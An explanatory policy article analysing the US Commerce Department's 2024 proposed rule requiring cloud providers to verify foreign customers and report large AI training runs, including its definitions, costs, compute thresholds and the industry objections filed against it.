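# The US Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers

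## Where the proposal came from and how it would have identified customers

On January 29, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls, proposed that American cloud companies verify who their foreign customers are. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required every American company that rents out computing infrastructure to keep a written procedure for identifying customers, impose the same duty on foreign companies that resell its services, and report certain AI training runs to the government. It would also have let the Secretary of Commerce bar particular foreigners, or everyone in a given country, from American cloud accounts. The proposal never became a final rule, and the archive entry Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, collected in March 2025, lists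 it as neither enacted nor final. The controls on remote access to AI chips that BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) belong to a separate rulemaking.

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is rented processing, storage or networking on which customers can run software of their own choosing. Unlike users of web-based email, who get only the supplier's program, IaaS customers get something closer to a bare computer, reached over the internet. They can install a shop's website on it, or a scientific simulation, or a tool for breaking into other people's networks. Know your customer (KYC) is a duty to establish who a customer is before serving them. The security company Duo pointed out in 2021 that the idea was not new, since financial firms already had to verify identities and collect information before doing business. Cloud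 companies had no such common practice. They told Commerce that they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment, and that each firm decided what else to collect.

### Two executive orders

The rule began with Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, Trump (2021) wrote that foreign attackers rent American servers, then move to new ones and destroy the evidence before investigators can obtain records through the courts. He added that foreign resellers make this easier because they stand between the attacker and the American company that owns the machines. The order relied chiefly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners once he has declared a national emergency. An earlier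 order had declared one over cyberattacks in 2015.

The order came a few weeks after major intrusions were discovered at two American companies, the security firm FireEye and the software maker SolarWinds. O'Brien (2021), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien*, asserted that abuse of American IaaS had played a role in every cyber incident of the previous four years, including those two, but he offered no evidence. According to Route Fifty's *Trump's last-day order clamps down on foreign access to US-based IaaS* (2021), Dmitri Alperovitch, a founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, argued more narrowly on Twitter that the policy could have helped the government gather more information.

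Trump's order gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days, until July 2021, to propose rules. That September, under the new administration, Commerce published an advance notice, a list of questions that an agency puts to the public before drafting rules. Several of the fifteen questions in the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021) concerned weak points in the scheme. Commerce asked whether a provider could check foreigners without in practice checking everybody, and whether the rules would reach the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Because attackers can often buy convincing false names and government documents, it asked whether the rules should put less weight on checks when an account opens and more on watching the account afterwards. It also asked what it could borrow from the Treasury's customer checks for banks.

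Commerce received 21 comments. Many commenters supported broad record-keeping, and most wanted Commerce to weigh the cost. Some doubted that identity checks would work, since capable attackers would evade them. Others asked for a risk-based approach, in which each provider designs its own checks to suit its products and customers. BIS later based much of the proposal on this approach.

Before any rule was proposed, President Biden issued a second order, Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence, on October 30, 2023. Trump has since revoked it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the order also called for American providers to report when foreigners used their machines to train large AI models of a kind useful for cyberattacks, and to make sure that their foreign resellers verified customers too. The 2024 proposal combined both orders in a single set of regulations.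 BIS accepted comments until April 29, 2024 and expected providers to comply within one year of a final rule.

### Which companies and services it covered

BIS took its definition of IaaS from Trump's order. The term covered any product that provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" and lets the customer run software that the provider has not chosen in advance. It included free trials, and it applied whether the customer rented a whole machine or part of a shared one, and whether the provider helped to run the system or only kept it available.

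In the preamble, the explanatory part of the document, BIS read this definition widely. It named three services as falling inside:

- content delivery networks, which keep copies of a website close to its visitors
- proxy services, which relay a user's traffic through another machine
- domain name resolution, which turns a web address into the number of the computer behind it

The proposed definition excluded domain name registration, because a registrar provides no computing resource. A reading wide enough to include content delivery networks is hard to reconcile with the rest of the definition, because a website owner who pays for such a network may never run any software on it.

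The duties would have applied to any "US person" offering IaaS. American resellers counted as providers too, though a company that only resold services could agree with its supplier to use the supplier's identification procedure. BIS excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, accepting commenters' 2021 argument that including them would go beyond Trump's order. The rule therefore would not have applied where a large American cloud company sold services through a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary, unless that subsidiary was reselling the parent's products. BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. It reached the upper figure by assuming that every telecommunications reseller in the country might also resell cloud services.

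The proposal treated customers as foreign if they fell outside its definition of a US person, which covered citizens, lawful permanent residents, entities organized under American law and anyone located in the United States. A Brazilian student renting a server while living in Boston would therefore have counted as a US person, but a company registered in Portugal and run there by an American citizen would have counted as foreign.

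### One foreign company opens an account

Each provider would have had to write and follow a customer identification program (CIP). Suppose a design studio in Lisbon wants to rent servers from an American provider. The studio's three owners, all Portuguese residents, hold 60, 30 and 10 percent of it.

The provider would first have had to find out whether the studio was foreign, so the rule would have affected Americans too. A foreign customer could otherwise avoid the check by claiming to be American, so the provider would have had to ask every applicant for some information. In the preamble, BIS had providers collect a minimum set of data from all customers and verify only the foreign ones. The proposed regulation required the full set of data only from foreigners, but it also required providers to use "reasonable due diligence" to ascertain the true identity of anyone who claimed to be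 a US person. An account was exempt from the rest of the rule once the provider had verified, by the same procedures it used for foreigners, that the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. An American customer would thus have had to pass something close to an identity check to be exempt. BIS seems to have been uneasy about this, since it asked for comments on whether the data would let providers tell foreigners from others, and on whether to require providers to delete what they had gathered about Americans.

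Having learned that the studio is foreign, the provider collects the required information before it opens the account:

- the studio's business name, with every other name under which it trades
- its principal place of business, the country under whose law it exists, and the places from which it will use the servers
- the names of its beneficial owners
- how it will pay and from what source, down to the card number, account number or cryptocurrency wallet
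- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which anyone reaches or administers the account, with the date and time of each visit

The provider would have to keep recording the last item for as long as the studio used the account. Trump's order had also listed national identification numbers among the minimum records the rules should cover. BIS left them out after concluding from public comments that checking them would be unduly burdensome and was unnecessary for establishing identity.

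A beneficial owner is a person who exercises substantial control over a customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. In the Lisbon studio, the holders of 60 and 30 percent qualify by their shares. The third owner, with 10 percent, qualifies only by exercising "substantial control", a phrase that BIS did not define and on which it invited comment. The provider would have had to collect and verify the same identifying details about these people as about the studio. The owners could not have avoided the rule by opening the account through a Delaware company. The company would be a US person, but its foreign beneficial owners would still have brought the account under the rule.

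The provider would then verify the customer's identity using documents, other methods, or both. Its CIP would have to explain which it used and, for documents, how it tested whether they were valid. BIS prescribed no particular document, but the provider should be able to form a reasonable belief that it knew the customer's true identity. If the ordinary checks left doubts about the studio, the provider would ask for more information about the individuals behind it, including those who signed for the account.

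For a customer whose identity stayed uncertain, the CIP had to state when the provider would refuse an account, when it would close one, and what redress an honest customer would have after failing the check. It also had to set terms for using an account while checks continued, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring. That provision is hard to reconcile with another in the same section, which called for verification before the account opened, and BIS asked the public whether it should allow early access at all. Early access matters because attackers who work quickly may need a rented server for only a few days.

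Once the account was running, the studio would have to tell the provider whenever it added a beneficial owner, and the provider would periodically recheck the information the studio had given it. The provider would keep the records, including a copy or description of any document it had relied on, for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. Only employees with a need to know could see them. BIS chose two years so that investigators could still find the customer's details if they came to suspect an account late.

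### Resellers, certificates and an exemption

If the studio had gone to a Portuguese company that resells American servers, the American provider might never have learned that the studio existed. The proposal addressed this through the contract between the two companies. The American provider could have done business only with foreign resellers that had their own written CIPs. A foreign reseller is a non-US person who holds an account with a US provider in order to resell its computing to others. If Commerce demanded a copy of a reseller's CIP, the provider would have had ten days to hand it over.

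The proposal also required providers to police their resellers. A provider that received evidence that a reseller had no working CIP, or was making no good-faith effort to keep attackers off the servers, had to take steps to close the reseller's account and report any malicious activity. It had to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, or if continuing would otherwise increase the risk of abuse. The proposal worked through providers because American regulators have much more power over them than they have directly over foreign resellers.

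Commerce would have monitored compliance through certifications that each provider filed when it began its CIP and every year after. The provider would have described how it verified foreign customers and detected attacks, and listed all its foreign resellers. It would also have reported how many foreign accounts had holders it had not yet verified, when it had opened each account, and when it would close it. Each year it would have had to attest that it had updated its CIP for new services and threats. It would have filed similar forms for its foreign resellers. A new provider could not have given an account to any foreign customer before filing its first certification. Commerce could then have inspected a CIP, ordered the provider to fix it, or requested an audit.

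A provider could ask the Secretary of Commerce to exempt it from keeping a CIP and filing certificates by approving its "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program". The program would have to look for what BIS called red flags, such as suspicious identity papers, unusual account activity, or a complaint from a victim or the police. The provider would then have to respond, perhaps by questioning the customer, suspending the account or notifying law enforcement. Its board or a senior manager would have to approve the program. In deciding whether to grant an exemption, the Secretary would also consider whether the provider cooperated voluntarily with investigators and had joined a consortium for sharing data about abuse.

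The exemption partly addresses the problem of false papers, which Commerce had raised in 2021. An attacker with a good forged passport can pass an identity check, but his activity on the server can still reveal him. However, an exempt provider would have fewer verified names to give investigators, and supplying those names was a main purpose of Trump's order. Some commenters had opposed all exemptions, arguing that they would defeat that purpose. BIS kept exemptions but set conditions. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence before granting one, could revoke it at any time, and could not use it to excuse a provider from reporting AI training.

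Trump's order set no penalties, so BIS proposed to apply those in IEEPA. A civil penalty could reach $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The maximum for a willful violation was a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. Violations included failing to keep a CIP, failing to submit a certificate, making a false statement to Commerce, and continuing to deal with a reseller that had no CIP.

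### Special measures

Identification does not keep out a customer who gives a true name. To exclude customers, the proposal had a separate power, which Trump's order called special measures. The first of the two measures would have let the Secretary prohibit accounts for foreign persons located in a particular foreign jurisdiction, or attach conditions to them. The second would have allowed the same for particular foreign persons, wherever they were. Both extended to the accounts of resellers.

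To act against a jurisdiction, the Secretary needed reasonable grounds to conclude that a "significant number" of foreign persons there were obtaining American IaaS for cyberattacks, or were offering IaaS that attackers used. BIS gave no figure for "significant". The Secretary would consider, among other factors, the extent to which attacks came from the jurisdiction and whether it had a treaty with the United States for sharing evidence in criminal cases. To act against a single foreign person, the Secretary had to find a pattern of such conduct, and consider how much of that person's business was legitimate and whether a milder measure would be enough. In either case, the Secretary would consult six other senior officials, including the Secretaries of State and the Treasury, and weigh the harm to American providers. Several commenters had warned in 2021 that the threat of such measures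 alone would drive foreign customers to foreign cloud providers.

The document is inconsistent about when a measure would take effect. According to BIS's preamble, the Secretary's determination would take effect 30 days after publication. Under the proposed regulation, the Secretary would impose the measure as soon as the determination was issued, but providers would not have to carry it out until at least 180 days later. The regulation's two provisions could both hold if a measure existed in law from the first day and bound providers only after six months, but the preamble's 30 days would still match neither date.

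The longer period may come from Trump's order, which also contains a 180-day delay but counts it from the date of the final identification rules. Under that order, the industry would have one grace period, after which the Secretary could act at once. The 2024 text would instead have started a new 180-day delay with every determination. A measure would also have lapsed 365 days after the determination unless the Secretary extended it. Without an extension, providers could have waited nearly half of a measure's term before they had to close any accounts, and the attackers whom both orders describe would have had six months' notice to move.

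## The case for the rule: rented servers, AI training runs and a market of few providers

### Attacks from American addresses

A hacker abroad can break into an American hospital from a rented server in Virginia. The traffic looks domestic to the hospital, so a filter that flags foreign connections lets it pass. American intelligence agencies watch foreign networks but have little legal freedom to watch domestic ones.

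Attackers have these advantages in addition to being able to change servers quickly, as Trump's order described. In the 2024 proposal, BIS added that such changes made it harder for the government to identify the victims of an attack and help them defend their networks. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said in the bureau's announcement of the proposal, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), that foreign attackers were now "on notice" that the government was acting to keep them off American cloud infrastructure.

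The SolarWinds intrusion is the best-known case. FireEye, itself a victim, reported in December 2020 that the attackers had mostly used rented virtual servers with internet addresses in the victim's country. In March 2021 General Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that foreign hackers were working from inside the United States because they understood the limits on what his agency could see there. He said they could finish before anyone obtained a warrant. These accounts are stronger evidence than O'Brien's unsupported claim.

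Supporters of the rule needed to show only that an identity check would leave records investigators could use, even if it did not stop such an attack. Suppose a hacker rents five servers in a row from three companies, using a new email address each time. Investigators who arrived a month late could still have connected the five rentals through the records that the proposal required each company to keep. A hacker with forged papers would have needed a new set for every account, or would have reused one set and so linked the accounts.

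There is little evidence of how much the rule would have achieved. BIS named no particular attack in the proposal. It conceded that it could not calculate the number of attacks, because skilled attackers hide their methods, and that it lacked the data to put a monetary value on the rule's benefits. In the SolarWinds intrusion, capable foreign attackers rented servers near their victims, but a passport check might not have exposed them. The US government attributed the intrusion to Russia's foreign intelligence service, which can presumably supply its officers with convincing identity documents.

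### Renting a chip instead of buying it

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the advanced chips used to train AI models, and it tightened the restrictions a year later. The controls covered the physical chips, but a Chinese company that could not buy them could still rent time on them in an American data center, because Commerce did not treat the rental as an export. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that no American rule restricted this access and that cloud companies had no duty to verify customers' identities before providing it.

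Egan and Heim opposed simply banning chip rentals, as a bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have done for China and Macau. They argued that under a ban, American cloud companies would lose market share while Chinese customers found other suppliers or built up their own industry. They also thought a rented chip was easier to control than a sold one. The seller of a chip cannot take it back or decide what the buyer does with it, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large cluster. A cloud company knows how much computing each customer uses and can cut the customer off at any time. But nobody can use that control selectively without knowing who the customers are, so they put identification first.

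BIS made a narrower argument. Its proposal concerned AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and the reporting duty applied to customers from every foreign country, Britain as well as China. The rule would not have closed the gap in the export controls, because providers would have had to report a training run but not ask permission for it, and the customer could have carried on training. The Secretary could have excluded customers through special measures, but only on grounds of cyberattacks. The government would have gained information about which foreigners were training large models on American machines. BIS dealt with access itself only in its separate rule of November 2026.

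### What providers would have reported

Section 7.308 of the proposed regulation required a provider to report any "covered transaction" of which it had "knowledge". A covered transaction was a deal with or for a foreign person that results or could result in the training of a large AI model of the kind the proposal defined.

BIS took its definition of knowledge from the export control regulations. It covers both certainty about a fact and awareness that the fact is highly probable, and regulators can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards what it knows or deliberately avoids finding out. A provider that saw a foreign customer reserve tens of thousands of AI chips for a month could not have protected itself by declining to ask why. Providers would also have had to describe the tools they used to detect such training in the certificates they filed about their customer identification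 programs. A provider exempt from those programs would not have filed a certificate but would still have had to report training runs.

One example in the regulation shows how far the reporting duty reached. An American company invests in a foreign company and pays part of the investment in credits for its own computing services. If the investor has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a qualifying model, it must report the deal, even though the foreign company has paid nothing for the computing. Large cloud companies have made roughly this type of investment in AI developers, though the best-known recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic, are American.

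In the other example, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign customer, and the planned model is too small to qualify. After training begins, the company changes the procedure or learns something new about what the model can do, and now has reason to believe the model will qualify. The deal becomes a covered transaction at that point.

The provider would have had 15 calendar days to report a transaction, counted from the transaction itself or from the day it learned of it. A foreign reseller would have had the same 15 days to report to its American supplier, which would have had to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. But if a reseller learned after six weeks that a customer had been training a qualifying model from the start, it could still have reported on time, while its supplier's 30 days would already have passed.

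In the preamble, BIS described the report as little more than the customer's identifying details and the fact that a training run existed. The regulation asked for a good deal more:

- much the same identifying details as a CIP, with the ultimate beneficial owner and the place from which the training request came
- the estimated number of computing operations in the run, with its expected start and end dates
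- information on training practices, apparently including the type of AI chip (the wording is garbled)
- how the trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, would be stored and protected
- any security incident in the last four years in which someone had gained unauthorized access to model weights or source code

BIS estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average. That is plausible if the provider only has to copy an account record, but hardly plausible if it has to find out from a foreign customer how it protects its model weights and whether anyone has stolen them since 2020. Commerce could then have asked for more information about anything that raised national security concerns, and the provider would have had another 15 days to answer.

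### How large is a large model?

The proposal covered large AI models able to assist with parts of a cyberattack, such as finding software vulnerabilities, deceiving people into giving up passwords, or spreading disinformation, but it did not specify how large a model had to be. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that this definition could have included every sufficiently large AI model. A cloud company cannot easily tell in advance what a customer's model will be able to do, so in practice the duty depended on technical conditions that the company could measure. BIS left those conditions to later interpretive rules, which it could revise as the technology changed, and said only that they might include the amount of computing used in training.

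President Biden's order contained a temporary threshold, in section 4.2(c), for use until Commerce set its own conditions. A model met it if training took more than 10^26 mathematical operations and ran on a cluster of machines in a single data center with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the threshold in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

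or about 12 days. Real training runs never reach the theoretical maximum, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 40 percent of the maximum the run would take 2.5 million seconds, about 29 days. A cluster of this size corresponds to roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, if each performs about 10^15 operations per second.

The second condition weakened the first. A customer with half as many chips could have performed the same 10^26 operations in 58 days and stayed outside the temporary definition, because its cluster was too slow. A customer could also have stayed outside it by dividing the work between two data centers, if neither was large enough to meet the definition alone.

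The 10^26 figure had a more serious problem by 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the count includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training, so it does not leave out a large part of the work. One reply observed that Anthropic's strongest models could still have exceeded the threshold, because the disclosure covered only "most" models.

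Anthropic is American, so its training would not have been reportable in any case. But a foreign developer with equally efficient methods could have trained a similarly capable model on rented American chips without triggering a report. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said of regulation in general that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, because much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported a California AI law, SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, a typical foreign developer would need more computing for the same result, and 10^26 would miss fewer foreign models than the Claude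 figures suggest.

This is a problem with the temporary threshold more than with the proposal, which let Commerce lower the threshold without rewriting the regulation. Egan and Heim argued in 2023 that any threshold would need regular revision as training became more efficient. With a lower threshold, though, reports could arrive too late. The cluster described in the order, running at 40 percent of capacity, would perform 10^25 operations in less than three days. A provider that recognized such a run only once it was under way could meet the 15-day reporting deadline and still tell Commerce about the model after it was finished.

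### A few companies as a checkpoint

The argument based on market concentration came mainly from researchers outside government. Training the most advanced models takes so much computing that most developers cannot afford to build their own data centers, so they rent from the few companies that own them. Egan and Heim called these companies a "natural checkpoint". A regulator that wants to know who is training very large models can ask a handful of cloud companies instead of searching for every AI developer.

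Cloud providers already have much of the necessary information because they bill by the chip-hour. One H100 running for an hour at 40 percent of its maximum performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations, so a run of 10^26 operations would appear on the customer's bill as about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, it would cost about $140 million. A provider would probably notice such a customer, unless the customer divided the work among several providers. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to cooperate with one another and with the government to prevent evasion.

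*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles that a government could ask cloud providers to take on: protecting models against theft, keeping records of who used how much computing, verifying what customers said about themselves and their work, and refusing service to those who broke the rules. It compares these roles to those of airlines, which check passengers' identities, keep records and deny boarding when the law requires it. Providers could probably use the billing and hardware data they already collect to tell a large training run from other uses and estimate its size. But they could not tell what data a customer was training on, or whether it had tested the model for dangerous abilities, without seeing the customer's code and data.

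Both papers proposed limiting these checks to computing on the scale of the most advanced models. Egan and Heim wanted a threshold that exempted everyone else, and Heim and colleagues had in mind workloads costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Both papers also favored extending the checks to American customers, because a dangerous model could just as well come from an American company. By contrast, the 2024 proposal would have required identification from a foreign student opening a free trial account, but no report on the largest training run in the country if the customer was American. The two papers therefore support the reporting duty much better than they support identity checks on every foreign account.

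BIS did not base the rule on market concentration. The proposal describes the market as "dominated by four large providers" only in its analysis of the effects on small businesses, to explain why BIS could not tell how many small providers there were. BIS also refused there to exempt small companies, because even one unregulated small provider could give attackers a way in. That is reasonable for hacking, since a hacker needs only one cheap server and can get it almost anywhere. Market concentration therefore adds little to the argument about hacking, but it matters for training runs, which need more chips than most providers own.

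Three American companies still dominate the general cloud market. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives these shares of worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure, as estimated by Synergy Research Group, a market analysis firm:

| Provider | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20% | 19% |
| Google Cloud | 13% | 16% |
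| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4% | 4% |

The first three together had 61 percent of a market worth $168 billion in the quarter. Their combined share has changed little in recent years. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put it at 61 percent in the third quarter of 2023, 62 percent a year later and 63 percent in 2025. These figures are only a rough guide to the market for rented AI chips, because they include spending on websites, databases and storage. A company can have a small share of the total market and still rent out many AI chips.

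Some of the fastest-growing providers are of this kind. CoreWeave, an American company that specializes in renting out AI chips, had almost no cloud revenue at the end of 2023. Two years later it was earning more than $1.5 billion a quarter and had become one of the ten largest providers, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. By the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX, which had bought the AI developer xAI, had 3 percent of the market, and Anthropic had 2 percent, the same as CoreWeave. The 2024 proposal would have given American newcomers the same duties as Amazon, so their growth would not have opened a gap in the rule. But Commerce would have had more companies to supervise, including some with less experience of screening customers.

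Foreign providers are a bigger problem, because the proposal bound them only when they resold American services. Alibaba is the fifth-largest cloud company in the world, and Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and China's three state telecommunications companies each have around 1 percent of the market. A customer who did not want Commerce to know about a training run could have used one of these companies, provided the company had enough suitable chips. Heim and colleagues thought their scheme would work only if other countries adopted it too, since AI developers could otherwise move to wherever oversight was weakest.

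A developer that owns its data centers does not need a provider. Egan and Heim suggested that a scheme might eventually cover large technology companies' use of their own machines, and Heim and colleagues argued that an AI company should not escape the checks by calling its computing internal. The 2024 proposal had no such provision because it regulated services offered to customers. It therefore did not cover models trained at home by the foreign developers with the most computing of their own, such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. These companies would have been subject to the reporting duty only when they rented from an American company or its resellers, which the export controls on chips gave them a reason to do.

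## The objections filed in 2024 and how far they hold

BIS received 522 submissions on the proposal, according to the law firm Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Some commenters wanted Commerce to abandon the disclosure requirements, while others wanted the rule to cover fewer products and companies. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized cloud companies, web hosts, data centers and domain registrars, objected to nearly every part of the proposal and asked Commerce to withdraw it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, shared the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American servers, but its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* urged the government to scrap both the identity checks and the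 AI reports.

### Whether identity checks would work

Both groups relied on *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors*, a September 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), whose members are executives, mostly from telecommunications and technology companies. NSTAC concluded that verifying foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce attackers' use of American servers. The hackers who most worry investigators, such as those backed by foreign governments, are the most able to evade a check. They can pass for Americans by giving an American street address and telephone number and connecting through a hijacked American computer, or they can break into servers rented by honest customers. Experts who briefed the committee warned that the trade in stolen identities would grow to meet demand, and that some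 attackers might move to foreign providers that do not cooperate with American investigators.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a robust market in stolen login details for cloud accounts, often dormant ones. A hacker who buys these details never faces the identity check for opening an account. The proposal's periodic rechecks and its log of internet addresses might have exposed some of these hackers, but only after they had started using the accounts.

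NSTAC's conclusion carries less weight against the 2024 proposal than the critics gave it. The committee studied Trump's order before BIS had published a draft rule. Its finding refers to the collection of national identification information, but BIS later left national identification numbers out of its proposal. Some of the experts also complained that the checks under discussion did not clearly cover foreign resellers' customers, but the proposal required those resellers to identify their customers. Nobody showed the committee a rigorous study, and one official admitted having no data on whether the checks would be useful. Other officials expected standardized records to help them monitor threats. The finding was therefore a judgment by executives whose industry would bear much of the cost.

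Driving attackers to foreign servers might be an advantage. NSTAC acknowledged that the effect would differ between agencies that rely on domestic legal process and those that collect intelligence overseas. An attacker who moved would lose the American IP address that makes his traffic look harmless, and the National Security Agency could watch him there. Investigators who depend on court orders to American companies would be worse off.

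The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that rented servers posed no special risk, since a criminal could buy a used laptop and connect to any open wireless network. But a hacker who did this in another country would not get the American IP address that a rented server provides.

The regulation's first stated purpose was to help law enforcement obtain records, and its second was prevention. Evasion by the most skilled hackers therefore matters less, because less skilled criminals would still leave a trail. ITIF doubted that the records would help, because which information is useful depends on the attack. This objection is fair for an attack in progress, when defenders need to know what the hacker is doing more than whose name is on the account, but it is less convincing for tracing the hacker afterwards, when payment details and connection logs are ordinary leads. ITIF sensibly proposed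 that, if Commerce went ahead, it should collect baseline data and later review whether the rule had helped identify attackers or had only changed their methods.

NSTAC and the coalition preferred to spread voluntary good practice. The International Center for Law & Economics had favored identity checks in its comment on the 2021 advance notice, and it gave a reason to doubt that voluntary practice would be enough. Cloud companies may not bear the social cost of the anonymous accounts they sell. When a hacker uses a rented server to shut down a hospital, the hospital pays for most of the damage, so the cloud company has too little reason to look closely at who is renting. Some providers invest heavily in detecting abuse, so the argument applies most strongly to those that do not.

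### What the checks would cost

BIS estimated that the rule would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The low figure assumes that the rule would affect 25 firms, and the high figure assumes 1,837. The estimates also use different discount rates, 3 percent for the low and 7 percent for the high, but this explains little of the gap between them.

BIS calculated the cost of checking new accounts by assuming that each check would take an operations manager about 20 minutes. At $118 an hour, including benefits and overhead, that comes to about $39. BIS then multiplied this by the number of accounts:

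| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms paying for checks | 20 | 1,837 |
| New accounts to check per firm each year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cost of one check | $38.94 | $38.94 |
| Cost to the industry each year | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |

The low estimate has 20 firms because BIS assumed that a fifth of the 25 had already done the necessary work.

The account numbers are implausibly low for a large cloud company. Even under the high estimate, Amazon would gain fewer than three new foreign customers a day. The low estimate implies 2,000 a year for all 20 firms. BIS gave no source for either figure. If one large provider opened a million foreign accounts a year, its checks alone would cost $39 million at BIS's price, more than half of the high cost estimate for the entire industry. The table also leaves out existing customers, although under the preamble providers would collect information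 from them too.

A company with a million customers would buy software rather than pay a manager to examine each one, and the cost of a check would probably fall well below $39. ITIF objected that without widely available electronic identity cards, staff would have to examine documents in many languages by hand. But the Internet Infrastructure Coalition described hiring outside vendors and building their checks into the sign-up page. BIS also thought most of the telecommunications resellers in its high estimate would not be affected. The estimate therefore has too many firms and too few accounts at the largest ones, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

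To show that BIS's figure of $39 was far too low, the coalition cited a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, a company that sells compliance software. The banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review, or roughly 13 to 115 times as much, and took between 31 and 210 days. Reviews that long are not the checks people go through to open an ordinary bank account. In the same survey, most banks carried out 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month, and nearly all had between 500 and 3,000 people managing the work. A bank within both ranges would complete at most eight reviews per employee each month. Banks may have to investigate where a client's money comes from and whether its transactions look like money laundering, whereas under the proposal, cloud providers would mainly have to find out who the customer was and how it paid. Elsewhere in its comment, the coalition said there was no evidence that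 bank rules were a useful model for the cloud, which undercuts its own comparison.

The coalition's objection about start-up costs was stronger. BIS estimated that developing an identification program would take 80 hours of a manager's time, worth $9,440. It counted only managers' and lawyers' hours, leaving out engineering work. One coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering and more than $1 million. The estimate comes from a single unnamed company with an interest in the outcome, but even a tenth of that amount would be more than ten times BIS's figure.

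BIS also seems to have miscalculated the government's own costs. It estimated that reviewing 500 notifications would cost $409,200, with two employees each spending ten hours per notification at $102.30 an hour. Those figures multiply to $1,023,000.

### Vague definitions and Americans' data

The coalition argued that the definition of IaaS could cover blogging platforms, cloud storage and virtual private networks, which encrypt a user's traffic and hide where it comes from. The main difficulty was the phrase "software that is not predefined", because the proposal defined neither "software" nor "predefined". According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, the Motion Picture Association had already read the definition broadly in a 2022 comment, applying it to web hosting, domain registration, online advertising and even payment processors.

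A folder of family photographs, one of the coalition's examples, should fall outside the definition because its owner cannot run software in it. But BIS had stretched the definition to include content delivery networks, so a lawyer advising a small web host would have had good reason to assume the rule covered the client, given fines of $250,000 per violation. The coalition counted more than 17,000 American firms in the industry category that best matched the definition, over nine times BIS's upper figure.

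Commerce could have fixed much of this with better drafting. The coalition suggested limiting "software" to programs that could harm other systems. It also wanted the rule to state that choosing from ready-made templates did not count as running one's own software. Both changes would have kept ordinary rented servers within the rule.

Providers would have had to question Americans however the rule was drafted, because NSTAC had found no technical method for telling foreign users from domestic ones quickly and accurately. The coalition proposed safe harbors, meaning practices that would automatically count as compliance. A provider could treat a customer as American if the person signed up from an American internet address, gave an American billing address, or declared American status. Under its proposal, services sold mainly to individuals and small businesses would be exempt.

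These safe harbors would have defeated the rule. An attacker can obtain an American internet address in minutes, as NSTAC itself assumed in its argument about evasion, and many hackers want a cheap retail server. Commerce therefore had to either ask Americans for proof or let foreigners avoid the checks at will. It could have reduced the intrusion by requiring proof only when an American's payment details or connection looked suspicious, but it would still have had to ask some Americans.

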